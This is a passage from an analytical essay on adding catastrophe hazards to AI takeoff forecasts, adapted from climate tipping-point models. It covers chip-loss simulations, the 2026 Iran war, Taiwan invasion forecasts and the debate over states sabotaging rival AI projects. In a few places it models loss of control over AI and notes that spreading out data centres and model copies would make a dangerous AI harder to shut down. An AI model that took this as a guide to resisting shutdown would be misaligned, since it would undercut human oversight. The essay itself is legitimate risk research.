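The same survival formula applies to outside shocks and to catastrophes caused by AI, but it can support opposite policies in the two cases. Suppose an AI milestone is ten years away, and a hazard of 2% a year gives an 18% chance of an event before then. Halving the speed of progress would delay the milestone to twenty years. If the hazard is a war over Taiwan with causes unrelated to AI, the delay raises the chance that war comes before the milestone to 33%, and even stopping AI development would not prevent the war.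 If each advance in AI carries the risk, as in Jones's model, the total chance stays at 18%, and stopping halfway to the milestone would reduce it to about 10%.

Spreading data centres across many countries and keeping copies of trained models would make AI progress more resistant to an attack, but would also make a dangerous AI harder to shut down. In a forecast of AI progress, a sudden loss of chips counts as damage, but in a model like Gan's it could act as a forced pause. Early in a takeoff, such a pause might lower the risk of catastrophe if safety research could continue with the remaining chips.

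The policies are not always opposed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that when risk comes from remaining at a dangerous level of technology, faster progress reduces exposure to both kinds of hazard. But their calculation assumes that no shock is severe enough to push technology backwards. In their example of a world reset to 1924, the yearly hazard might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

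A hazard to AI development can also depend on how capable AI is. If one country attacked another's data centres because it feared its rival's AI progress, the probability of an attack would rise as AI improved, just as the probability of losing control does in Gan's model. The same equation could describe both hazards before the event, but the loss of control would be permanent, whereas a world that had lost chips in an attack could start to rebuild.

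## Sudden loss of chips and researchers: a simulation, a war and the historical record

To include shocks in an AI forecast, a modeller needs the probability of each shock and the delay it would cause. DSICE treats the damage as a permanent loss of a share of output. The delay to AI progress depends on what is lost, since a company can replace chips much faster than it can replace a chip factory or a team of researchers. Evidence on these differences comes from a simulation of lost computing power, the 2026 war in Iran, and research on the damage of the 1930s and 1940s.

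### Losing chips and losing chip production

The simulation combines a forecast of the world's AI computing power with estimates of the American and Chinese shares and the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. It first estimates when a country's leading AI project will reach a given level of effective compute, such as that needed for superintelligence. Removing some of the computing power makes that date later, and the difference is the delay. Software progress slows too, because researchers have less computing power for experiments. Its purpose was to test sabotage as a deterrent, but much of the arithmetic also applies to accidents and natural disasters.

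| What the country loses | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of installed computing power, once | Very short |
| Most new chip production, for years | At its peak, nearly ten times as long, but much shorter if the loss comes late |
| Both | Peak not much longer, but a late loss still causes a substantial delay |
| Both, plus 90% of the computing power added in every later month | Much longer |

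Overall, the loss causes a delay of roughly one to five years rather than a permanent stop. If it comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years.

The first row is surprising, but a simple calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose that the stock of chips would have grown by a factor G each year, that a disaster destroys a share ℓ of it, and that factories keep delivering chips on the original schedule. After t years, the stock as a share of its planned size is

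1 − ℓ·e^(−δt) / G^t,

where δ is GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year. The gap closes because the destroyed chips would have worn out anyway, and because they would have made up a smaller and smaller part of a growing stock. The table uses the fastest and slowest growth in METR's simplified forecast.

| Planned growth per year | Share destroyed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
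| 2.6-fold | 50% | 86% | 96% | 99% |
| 2.6-fold | 90% | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| 1.25-fold | 50% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| 1.25-fold | 90% | 47% | 68% | 81% |

If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, losing 90% of it initially sets it back by 2.4 years. The stock is about four months behind schedule after one year and about one month behind after two. This is milder than a level loss in the climate models, where the economy stays on the lower path. However, the lower rows of the table show that the stock recovers this quickly only when investment is very rapid.

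A halt in chip production has a more lasting effect. If factories deliver nothing for two years and then resume at their previous rate, every later delivery comes two years late, and the delay doesn't shrink by itself. Going by GATE's construction times, replacing destroyed factories would take about two years even in normal conditions.

The date of the halt matters because a project close to its goal already has most of the chips it needs. Suppose that chip production stops for good, existing chips keep working, and better algorithms still double effective compute every year. If the number of chips would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, a milestone three years away would have needed 17.6 times as many chips. Better algorithms would need an extra 4.1 years to make up that factor. A milestone three months away would have needed only 27% more chips, which algorithms would make up in about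 four extra months. In reality, production would eventually recover, which would shorten the delay, but the lack of chips would also slow software research and lengthen it.

### Pooling the chips that remain

A government could respond to a loss by giving the surviving chips to its leading AI company. In the simulation, that company receives 90% of the country's remaining and future computing power and uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay even when the country has lost both installed chips and chip production. If the country has lost only chip production, the company can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the loss.

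Suppose, for example, that the leading company owns 25% of the country's computing power and uses 37% of its share to serve customers, which is the simulation's starting figure. Research then gets about 16% of the national total. If the country loses 80% of its chips, pools the rest and gives 90% of that pool to research, research gets 18% of the original total, slightly more than before. Other companies would have almost nothing left and customers would lose most of their AI services, but neither loss appears in a measure of delay to superintelligence.

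### The assumption that the country keeps racing

All these results assume that the country spends whatever it takes to keep to its original building schedule, which is far from certain. Private investors and insurers might well refuse to back data centres that an enemy could destroy, and the government would then have to replace their money.

This assumption can matter more than the destruction. With 2.6-fold growth and a 90% loss, the stock returns to 93% of its planned size after two years. If frightened investors cut purchases to half the planned level, it reaches only 47%. If they halve purchases but no chips are destroyed, it reaches only 54%. A forecast of a shock therefore needs an estimate of how people would respond, and the simulation provides a scenario of that response rather than a prediction.

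The simulated delays also depend heavily on the AI Futures Project's assumption of fast software progress. If algorithms improved slowly, they would make up for fewer missing chips. The simulation also removes only computing power, leaving researchers, power grids and the rest of the economy unharmed. A war that destroyed most of a large country's data centres would probably harm those as well, so the simulated delays are more convincing as the effect of losing chips than as the effect of a war.

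### What the war in Iran was expected to do

The war in Iran caused a smaller shock to the real supply chain. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly closed. The closure interrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) set out what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months, and forecast that the war would not be "a huge deal" for AI unless it escalated dramatically.

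The reasoning depends on how profitable chips are. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity. Epoch AI estimated TSMC's 2024 electricity bill at $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue, while its operating margin was above 50%. Even if power became ten times as expensive, the bill would be less than 30% of revenue and TSMC would still be profitable. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%.

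Working data centres can also absorb high energy prices. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for more than $15,000 a year. Planned data centres are more vulnerable, because a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could be enough to get some of them cancelled. American projects had some protection, since the country produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already working at full capacity.

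Epoch AI rated the risk as low for Asian chip factories, medium to high for Gulf data centres, and high for investment from the Gulf. It considered the loss of that investment perhaps the most important direct effect. Still, the Gulf contributed tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide AI capital spending might soon exceed $1 trillion. The Gulf was also unlikely ever to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres.

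### What has happened since

The strait did stay closed to normal traffic, as the forecast's condition required. A ceasefire renewed in June broke down, and by mid-August Iran was attacking ships again, as Saul, Stewart and Ali reported in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (2026). In early December, the number of ships crossing with their transponders on was 6% of its pre-war level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026).

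Supply fell much less than that figure suggests. Some tankers crossed with their transponders off, and pipelines carried some oil around the strait. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites an estimate that oil flows from Gulf countries other than Iran were at 81% of their pre-war level in September. But the recovery was unsteady. By a different estimate, crude exports through the strait dropped from about 77% of the pre-war level in late September to about 60% a week later. A modeller who measured the supply shock by the fall in visible traffic would have overstated it several times over.

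Helium had no comparable way around the blockade. About 30% of the world's supply was still cut off in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away during production, and the alternatives are far more expensive. Taiwan looked especially exposed because nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports in 2025 came from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

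Taiwan's buyers found another supplier within months. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). This fits Epoch AI's expectation that chipmakers would outbid other users. Epoch AI cites one estimate that chipmaking uses 24% of the world's helium, so the 70% that remained was almost three times what chipmakers needed. If they still got all the helium they needed, everyone else would have 39% less.

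Chip production therefore seems to have continued, although the public evidence is thin. A chemist who spoke to Marketplace had not heard of any company closing its plants. The memory maker SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" of the shortage affecting it, but neither statement is a measurement of output. Polar Semiconductor, a small American manufacturer, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

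The war is a poor guide to the effects of losing chip factories, because Taiwan could buy helium from America but nobody could replace Taiwan's advanced chips at short notice. Its main lesson for a model is that losing a third of an input need not cut output by a third. How much an industry loses depends on whether it can outbid other buyers for what remains, and AI companies and their suppliers can pay a great deal.

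### Damaged data centres in the Gulf

Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. Recovery at a particular site can therefore be slow even when the world's stock of chips grows quickly. The damage was small compared with the $220 billion that Amazon committed to infrastructure for 2026 (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

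The attacks also exposed a weakness in the usual protection against failure. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a failure in one leaves the others running. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what the services were designed to withstand. Two sites that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year have a 0.01% chance of both failing if their failures are independent, but that chance could be close to 1% if a single war is the main danger to both. A takeoff model that gave each data centre its own independent hazard would therefore underestimate the chance of losing several at once.

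Gulf AI projects have so far mostly continued in altered form. The United Arab Emirates had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus, but sources told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Construction of the first gigawatt was expected to continue with extra protection. G42, the company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the sites is self-insurance in Lemoine and Traeger's sense, because it limits what one attack can destroy without making war less likely. The project's continuation does not show whether the forecast about Gulf investment is right, because a government can protect its own campus while investing less in foreign companies.

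### Bombed buildings and dismissed scientists

Neither the simulation nor the war removed researchers on a large scale. The best evidence on the effects of losing researchers comes from Germany, where the Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two shocks to compare how much scientists and facilities matter to science departments.

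The dismissals and the bombs struck some departments much harder than others, for reasons that had little to do with how productive the departments were. Waldinger could therefore compare how research output changed in departments that lost a lot with how it changed in departments that lost little. Simply comparing departments with many and few scientists would not have worked, because good departments attract both people and money.

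| Loss of 10% | Fall in a department's output at first | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Output stayed lower |
| Buildings and facilities | 0.05 standard deviations | Output recovered |

A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ. If their output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take a department from the middle of the ranking to the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 would take it to the 48th. Losing scientists was four times as harmful at first as damage to buildings, and the difference grew as the buildings were rebuilt.

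Losing star scientists did much more harm, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department that loses them also loses many of the people it would have hired later, which helps to explain why the damage lasted. In an interview with the research-data company Clarivate, Waldinger said the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run".

Cities also recovered from bombing. In Japan, American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared each city's wartime loss of population with its later growth, and found that the cities that had shrunk most tended to grow fastest afterwards. Most cities regained their former size relative to others within about 15 years. Davis and Weinstein (2008) found that a typical city also recovered its share of manufacturing, and even the particular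 industries it had before the war.

The Japanese result gives some reason to expect that a chip industry would return to a devastated region, but 15 years is a very long time in an AI forecast, and the industry might not return before the end of a takeoff. Both sets of studies also compare places within a country, which can hide changes in the country as a whole. If every city fell behind by the same proportion, their relative sizes would not change. But many dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so the world lost less science than the German departments did. Similarly, researchers who leave a damaged AI company may join a rival.

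The four-to-one ratio should not go into an AI model unchanged. Most science of the 1930s needed far less expensive equipment than AI research does today, so a modern laboratory that lost its computers would suffer more than a German department that lost a building. But the compute-loss simulation does omit the possibility that a shock also scatters the leading research teams, which new chips would not restore.

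### Knowledge with and without copies

Published algorithms survive the destruction of any laboratory, which is largely why the simulated country does not have to start again.

Unpublished knowledge is easier to lose. In September 2026, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates, as Haranas reported. Customers with copies elsewhere could continue. A trained AI model or an unpublished algorithm could be lost in the same way if every copy were in the affected area. A company that keeps few copies of its best model to protect it from theft makes permanent loss more likely.

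Some knowledge can't be copied because it consists of skill and judgement that researchers have never written down. German departments could still read the papers of the scientists they had lost, but that did not restore their output. The AI Futures Model represents part of this skill as research taste, which at first belongs mainly to human experts. As AI takes over more of the research, the skill moves into trained models, which a company can copy in full but can run only on chips. Late in a takeoff, losing computing power would therefore do more harm than losing researchers, the reverse of what Waldinger found for German science.

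## What carries over: adding a hazard to a takeoff model

The compute-loss simulation estimates the delay from a shock, but not the probability that one happens before the takeoff ends. The hazard rates in the climate models can supply that probability. The choice of hazard matters because each kind responds differently to the speed of AI progress.

### One takeoff under three hazards

Suppose a takeoff requires six units of progress, each perhaps a tenfold increase in effective compute, and that developers complete one unit a year.

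With a constant hazard, the probability of a shock is 3% every year. With a level-dependent hazard, like the one in DSICE, the probability is 1% times the level reached, so it rises from 1% in the first year to 6% in the sixth. With a threshold-crossing hazard, like Lemoine and Traeger's, the unknown danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere within 30 units, and the takeoff covers six of them.

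The chances of a shock before the end are then

constant: 1 − 0.97⁶ = 16.7%,

level-dependent: 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.94 = 19.3%,

threshold-crossing: 6/30 = 20%.

These rates are invented, and they give similar totals on purpose. The differences appear when the pace changes.

| Hazard | One unit a year | Two units a year | One unit a year, with a two-year pause after the third unit |
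|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 16.7% | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| Level-dependent | 19.3% | 11.6% | 24.1% |
| Threshold-crossing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At double speed, the takeoff lasts three years instead of six. Under the constant hazard, this avoids three years of risk. Under the level-dependent hazard, AI reaches the dangerous levels sooner but spends only half as long at each. Under the threshold-crossing hazard, the extra speed doesn't lower the total risk, because the takeoff still passes through the same six units, and the danger point is as likely as before to be among them. The yearly risk roughly doubles, from 3.3–4.0% to 6.7–7.7%, which cancels the gain from having fewer years.

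The same result follows from the formulas for continuous time. If a takeoff covers X units at a speed of v units a year, a constant hazard h adds up to hX/v, and a level-dependent hazard of k per unit adds up to kX²/(2v). With a danger point spread over B units, the chance of a shock is X/B, which doesn't contain v at all. (In continuous time, the level-dependent risk falls from 16.5% to 8.6%. The table has higher figures because it uses yearly steps and applies the level reached by the end of each year to the whole year.)

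Under the constant hazard, a two-year pause adds two more years at 3%, whenever it comes. Under the level-dependent hazard, the same pause adds nothing before the first unit but raises the total risk to 27.2% after the fifth. Under the threshold-crossing hazard, a pause adds no risk, but only stopping for good reduces it, because a project that resumes still has the remaining units ahead. A project that ends after three units has run half the risk and faces no more. Similarly, a planet that stops warming is safe in Lemoine and Traeger's model, but not in DSICE.

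In real takeoff models, progress often speeds up. Suppose the six units take 2, 1.5, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 years. The total is still six years, so the constant hazard still gives 16.7%, and the threshold-crossing hazard still gives 20%. But the level-dependent risk falls from 19.3% to 14.2%, because the takeoff spends little time at the highest levels. A modeller therefore can't calculate this risk from the takeoff's total length alone.

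A takeoff could face all three hazards at once. If they are independent, the chances of avoiding each one multiply, and the probability of at least one shock is 46% at normal speed and 35% at double speed. Doubling the speed still lowers the risk, but by less than it would if all three hazards depended only on calendar time.

### Wars that follow the calendar

A war over territory is the clearest case of a hazard that depends on the date rather than on AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on what AI forecasts leave out, lists several reasons unrelated to AI why China might attack Taiwan. The Chinese army hopes to be ready for this war by 2027, its centenary. China's leaders may expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken the country later, and Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies, may want to take the island in his lifetime.

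A hazard that depends on calendar time can still vary. US officials consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption campaigns have held back the Chinese army, and China is waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election. If the pro-independence party wins again, China may consider force. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, also ties the danger to Taiwanese politics, and expects Xi to hold off in the coming years unless Taiwan declares independence or crosses another of Beijing's red lines.

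This suggests that the hazard is low until early 2028, then rises if the election goes badly for China. A takeoff that ends in 2027 faces much less risk under this pattern than under a constant hazard with the same total.

According to the essay, developments in AI could change whether and when China invades. A modeller could allow for this by adding a small level-dependent term to the calendar rate. Earthquakes don't need this term, and natural pandemics probably don't either.

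### From a cumulative forecast to a yearly rate

Forecasters usually give the probability that something happens by a certain date, while a model needs a rate for each year. If the probability over n years is P and the hazard is constant, the yearly hazard is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 20% chance over five years converts to an annual chance of 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or about 4.4%. Simple division would give 4%, and its error grows with the probability. A 70% chance over ten years converts to 11.3% a year, while division would give 7%.

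Two forecasts with different dates show whether the rate changes over time. If the probability of an event is P₁ by the earlier date and P₂ by the later one, the chance that it happens between them, given that it hasn't happened by the earlier date, is (P₂ − P₁)/(1 − P₁). The same formula as before then converts this chance into a yearly rate. Lontzek and colleagues got the hazard in DSICE by a similar conversion.

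*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, on the prediction market Manifold, stood at 32% in about May 2026, with some 3.7 years to go. That is a yearly hazard of 1 − 0.68^(1/3.7), or about 10%. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers several dates, and a related Metaculus question covers a blockade.

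| Forecast | Period | Probability in the period | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, Manifold | May 2026 to end of 2029 | 32% | 10% |
| Invasion, Metaculus | November 2025 to end of 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| Blockade, Metaculus | November 2025 to end of 2029 | 40% | 12% |
| Blockade, Metaculus | 2030 to 2034, if none before | 50% | 13% |

The last row comes from forecasts of 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. A constant hazard of 12% or 13% a year fits both, so these forecasters seem to expect about the same danger every year. However, only 90 people had answered the blockade question, compared with 886 for the invasion question.

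If the chance of an invasion were a constant 5% a year, the chance of one during a six-year takeoff would be 26%. At 10% a year, it would be 47%. Both six-year figures are well above the 16.7% in the worked example. Much of the gap between the two sites may exist because Manifold's figure includes the two years after the Taiwanese election, while Metaculus's stops just before it.

A modeller can account for this unevenness by varying the rate over time. If only 5 percentage points of Manifold's 32% fall before 2028, the hazard is about 3% a year until the end of 2027 and 15% a year in 2028 and 2029. A takeoff that began in May 2026 and finished at the end of 2027 would then face a 5% risk, compared with 16% under the constant 10% hazard.

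The choice of event matters at least as much as the arithmetic. A blockade could cut off chip exports without an invasion, so a forecaster who models only an invasion leaves out a shock that may be more likely. But adding the two rates would double-count the invasions that include a blockade, and there would be many of those. Neither forecast gives the probability that chip exports stop, because a blockade might be brief or let some cargo through.

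### Sabotage by a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI progress could provoke attacks. A country that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Because its rivals could not trust it to hold back, they would sabotage its leading project before it was finished, starting with covert operations and cyberattacks and moving on to missile strikes if those failed. Each government would expect this and so have a reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

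If the argument is right, the hazard of sabotage rises with capability. If the rival remains afraid for as long as the powerful AI exists, it could attack in any year, and the hazard is level-dependent. If it attacks only when the project passes a red line, the hazard is threshold-crossing, and a project that stops below the line is safe from sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as one such line. A red line that both sides know would concentrate the risk at one level instead of spreading it over 30 units.

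A rival may also care more about how far behind the leader it is than about the leader's level. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. If the hazard depends on the size of the lead, speed can have the opposite effect from the one in the worked example. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year for each unit of lead, and the leader starts one unit ahead.

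If both countries advance by one unit a year, the lead stays at one unit and the chance of sabotage over the six-year takeoff is 11.4%. If both double their speed and the lead doesn't change, the chance falls to 5.9%. But if only the leader doubles its speed, the lead grows to two, three and then four units, and the chance rises to 17.0%, even though the takeoff is half as long.

Even this pattern may not hold at very high speeds. In Delaney's account, China would have time to notice and respond to a takeoff over months or years, but a sudden leap might surprise it. The hazard could then be highest at intermediate speeds, since a slow takeoff might never produce a frightening lead.

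#### Reasons for doubt

Critics question whether a rival would know when to attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) points out that governments can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than comparable American ones. A government could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a superintelligence project when its owner only wants to offer cloud computing. The hazard would then depend on how advanced a project looks, so sabotage could come far too early or not at all.

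*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, adds that a country can approach a red line in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and foreign governments have to judge with less information.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility would make frightened governments more likely to attack early or by mistake. They blame this danger on the race for superintelligence, not on their proposals, which include inspections and talks about red lines. Their reply is a good reason for forecasters not to set the hazard to zero at low levels of capability. It also weakens the case for a rate that depends only on the level of capability, because the hazard would be less closely tied to actual progress.

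A rival that sees the danger might still hold back. China would have to fear retaliation and perhaps nuclear war, and might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. In their critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Much of this disagreement is therefore about takeoff speed, which a takeoff model already estimates.

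The attacks might also do less damage than the theory requires. As MIRI notes, developers can restart training from the last version saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about a race between the United States and China, mutual sabotage continuously slowed both sides but never stopped them.

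These exercises are few and informal, but they suggest modelling sabotage as slower progress instead of a sudden loss. If sabotage cut progress from 1 to 0.8 units a year, the takeoff would last seven and a half years instead of six. With a constant hazard of 3% a year, the chance of a shock during the takeoff would rise from 16.7% to 20.4%. Even sabotage with little direct effect would therefore make a war or an earthquake during the takeoff more likely.

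Another objection concerns deterrence. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that halting a project leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so even a credible threat might not make the country stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the country would at least have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. If Rehman and colleagues are right, the forecast risk rises, because the leader would continue to the levels where an attack is most likely.

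No record of such attacks exists to settle these questions. Iran hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but during a war that had other causes. Those strikes make it more plausible that a state would attack AI infrastructure, but they are not evidence that AI progress would provoke an attack.

#### Putting a number on it

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone developed superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that America would back down. Delaney presents the product, about 25%, as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by six months or more. But by Delaney's definitions, the first two conditions already imply such a delay. A modeller interested in the delay, whether or not America then backs down, should use 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

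Either figure applies to the whole path to superintelligence, not to a year. Turning it into a constant yearly rate would assume that a takeoff twice as fast has roughly half the risk, which Delaney doesn't assume. A threshold-crossing hazard avoids this because it gives the same risk at any speed. In the six-unit example, the risk is 25% if the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in a 24-unit range, and 42% if the range is about 14 units.

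Forecasters could help choose between the hazards by answering conditional questions. In a survey, they could estimate the chance of sabotage before superintelligence, and how that chance would change if progress were twice as fast or if the leading project paused for two years. The table for the worked example shows how much the answers should differ under each hazard.

### Separate settings for probability, transition time and size

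DSICE gives each tipping event its own probability, transition time and final loss. Lontzek and colleagues placed nine parts of the climate, from Arctic sea ice to the West African monsoon, on a grid of these settings. They called the exercise somewhat subjective, but concluded from it that the best policies for different tipping points could differ profoundly.

The same grid would be useful for AI shocks. A missile strike on data centres does all its damage at once, so its transition time is close to zero. A halt in chip deliveries does little harm on the first day, because existing chips keep working, but the harm grows as the stock falls further behind its planned size. If the stock was planned to grow 2.6-fold a year and all deliveries stopped, it would be at 38% of the plan after one year and 15% after two, even if no chip wore out. If it was planned to grow only 1.25-fold a year, the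 figures would be 80% and 64%. The transition time for an AI shock therefore depends partly on how fast the industry was growing.

Separate settings for probability and loss also show where people disagree. The essay on Taiwan cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of a war and still enter very different losses. A single average would hide the source of their disagreement. It would also hide differences between risks, since a 10% chance of losing a fifth of all chips has the same expected loss as a 2% chance of losing every chip but calls for different precautions.

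Some policies change more than one setting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, both to keep its progress going and to deter conflict. Resilience reduces the size of the loss. If it also leads a rival to see an attack as pointless, it lowers the hazard too. A model with separate settings for loss and hazard can test each effect separately. For AI, the model would also need a setting for recovery, since companies can replace many of the chips they lose.

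### Multipliers between shocks

In the five-element climate model, the tipping of Greenland's ice sheet multiplies the hazard of an Atlantic circulation collapse. One AI shock could similarly raise the hazard of another. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. The essay on Taiwan adds that leaders might first grasp the importance of advanced AI during such a war, and then attack each other's chip factories and data centres.

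Suppose that a war has the constant hazard of 3% a year from the worked example, and that sabotage has the hazard of 1% times the level reached. Suppose also that a war triples the hazard of sabotage from the following year on. Over the six years, this link raises the chance of sabotage only from 19.3% to 22.4%, because a war is unlikely to start early enough to make much difference. If a war does start in the first year, the chance is 48%. As in the climate models, the link adds little to today's forecast but should change it sharply after a first event.

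Multipliers can also be smaller than one. A war that cut America off from Taiwanese chips could shrink its lead in AI, which would give China less reason for sabotage. The war would lower the risk of sabotage only if this effect outweighed the general escalation, so a modeller should try multipliers above and below one.

### Modules from several studies

Published estimates of AI shocks describe different events. Manifold's traders estimate the chance of a full-scale invasion, Delaney estimates the chance of a six-month delay through sabotage, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that a war derails AI by 2043. An average of these numbers would be meaningless, but a modeller could connect the underlying models, as Dietz and colleagues did for climate tipping points.

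For AI, the common base could be GATE or the AI Futures Model. One module would draw the date of a war from the Taiwan forecasts, another would tie sabotage to the capability or lead that the base model calculates, and a third would use the compute-loss simulation to turn each event into a loss of chips. Switching the modules on one at a time would show how much each shock adds under the same assumptions about growth. It would also help show which guess deserves more research. For example, if doubling the sabotage rate hardly changed the total but doubling the Taiwan rate changed it a lot, the Taiwan rate would deserve more research.

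Each module would have the weaknesses of its source, and modules could overlap. An attack on American data centres during a war over Taiwan could belong to the war module or the sabotage module, and the model will count it twice unless the modeller assigns it to one of them.

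## Where the climate analogy fails

Forecasters can reuse a hazard rate from a climate model in a takeoff model, but the effects that follow the event are harder to carry over. In DSICE, a tipping event causes damage that builds slowly and is permanent, whereas a missile strike on data centres causes immediate damage, after which the owners can start to rebuild.

### A loss that grows and a loss that shrinks

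In DSICE's default case, the loss from tipping grows evenly for 50 years, reaches 10% of world output and stays there.

A one-time loss of chips follows the opposite course. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the stock would also have grown 2.5-fold a year, but a disaster destroys half of it while factories keep delivering on schedule. At GATE's depreciation rate, the two losses develop as follows.

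| Time since the event | World output lost to tipping in DSICE | Shortfall in chips after losing half |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | 50% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 15% |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 4% |
| 5 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 years | 10% | 0% |
| 100 years | 10% | 0% |

The columns measure different things, so only their shapes over time are comparable. About 70% of the total chip shortfall occurs in the first year. In DSICE, the first five years account for 0.3% of the loss in the century after the trigger.

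The date of the event therefore matters much more for AI than for climate. Whether tipping begins in 2080 or 2083 makes little difference to DSICE's planner. But a company that loses half its chips three years before a planned training run will be 1% short of chips when the run starts, while one that loses them three months before will be 37% short.

Some of the damage lasts, because research that nobody did during the shortage is still missing after the chips are back. In the AI Futures Model, the slowdown over the recovery adds up to a little over three months of missing research. This is a small loss in the level of research, and it takes less time to make up as research speeds up.

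DSICE's transition time still suits shocks that build up gradually, such as a halt in chip deliveries, but its final phase, in which the loss never ends, needs to be replaced.

### Catastrophes that an economy can recover from

The absorbing state is easy to replace, because a Markov chain does not need one. Suppose an industry has a 5% chance each year of moving from "normal" to "damaged", and a 50% chance each year of moving back. In the long run, it spends about 9% of its years damaged. If it could not move back, it would eventually be damaged permanently. Bara and colleagues already let parts of the climate recover this way, but very slowly.

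*Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (2015), by van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, compares permanent catastrophes with temporary ones to show how the best policy changes when recovery is possible. In their model, a planner divides output between consumption and new capital, such as machines and buildings, and decides how much fossil fuel to burn. The hazard of a catastrophe rises with the carbon in the air, from 2.5% a year at the starting amount to 6.7% at twice that amount, so the average wait falls from 40 years to 15. These rates are many times higher than DSICE's, and they call their calculations illustrative, so the differences between types of catastrophe are more informative than the dollar amounts.

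In their main case, the catastrophe permanently lowers productivity by 20%, so the same machines and workers produce a fifth less. The planner can soften the blow by saving more beforehand. The extra reward for saving is the precautionary return,

θ = h · (value of an extra dollar after the catastrophe / its value before − 1),

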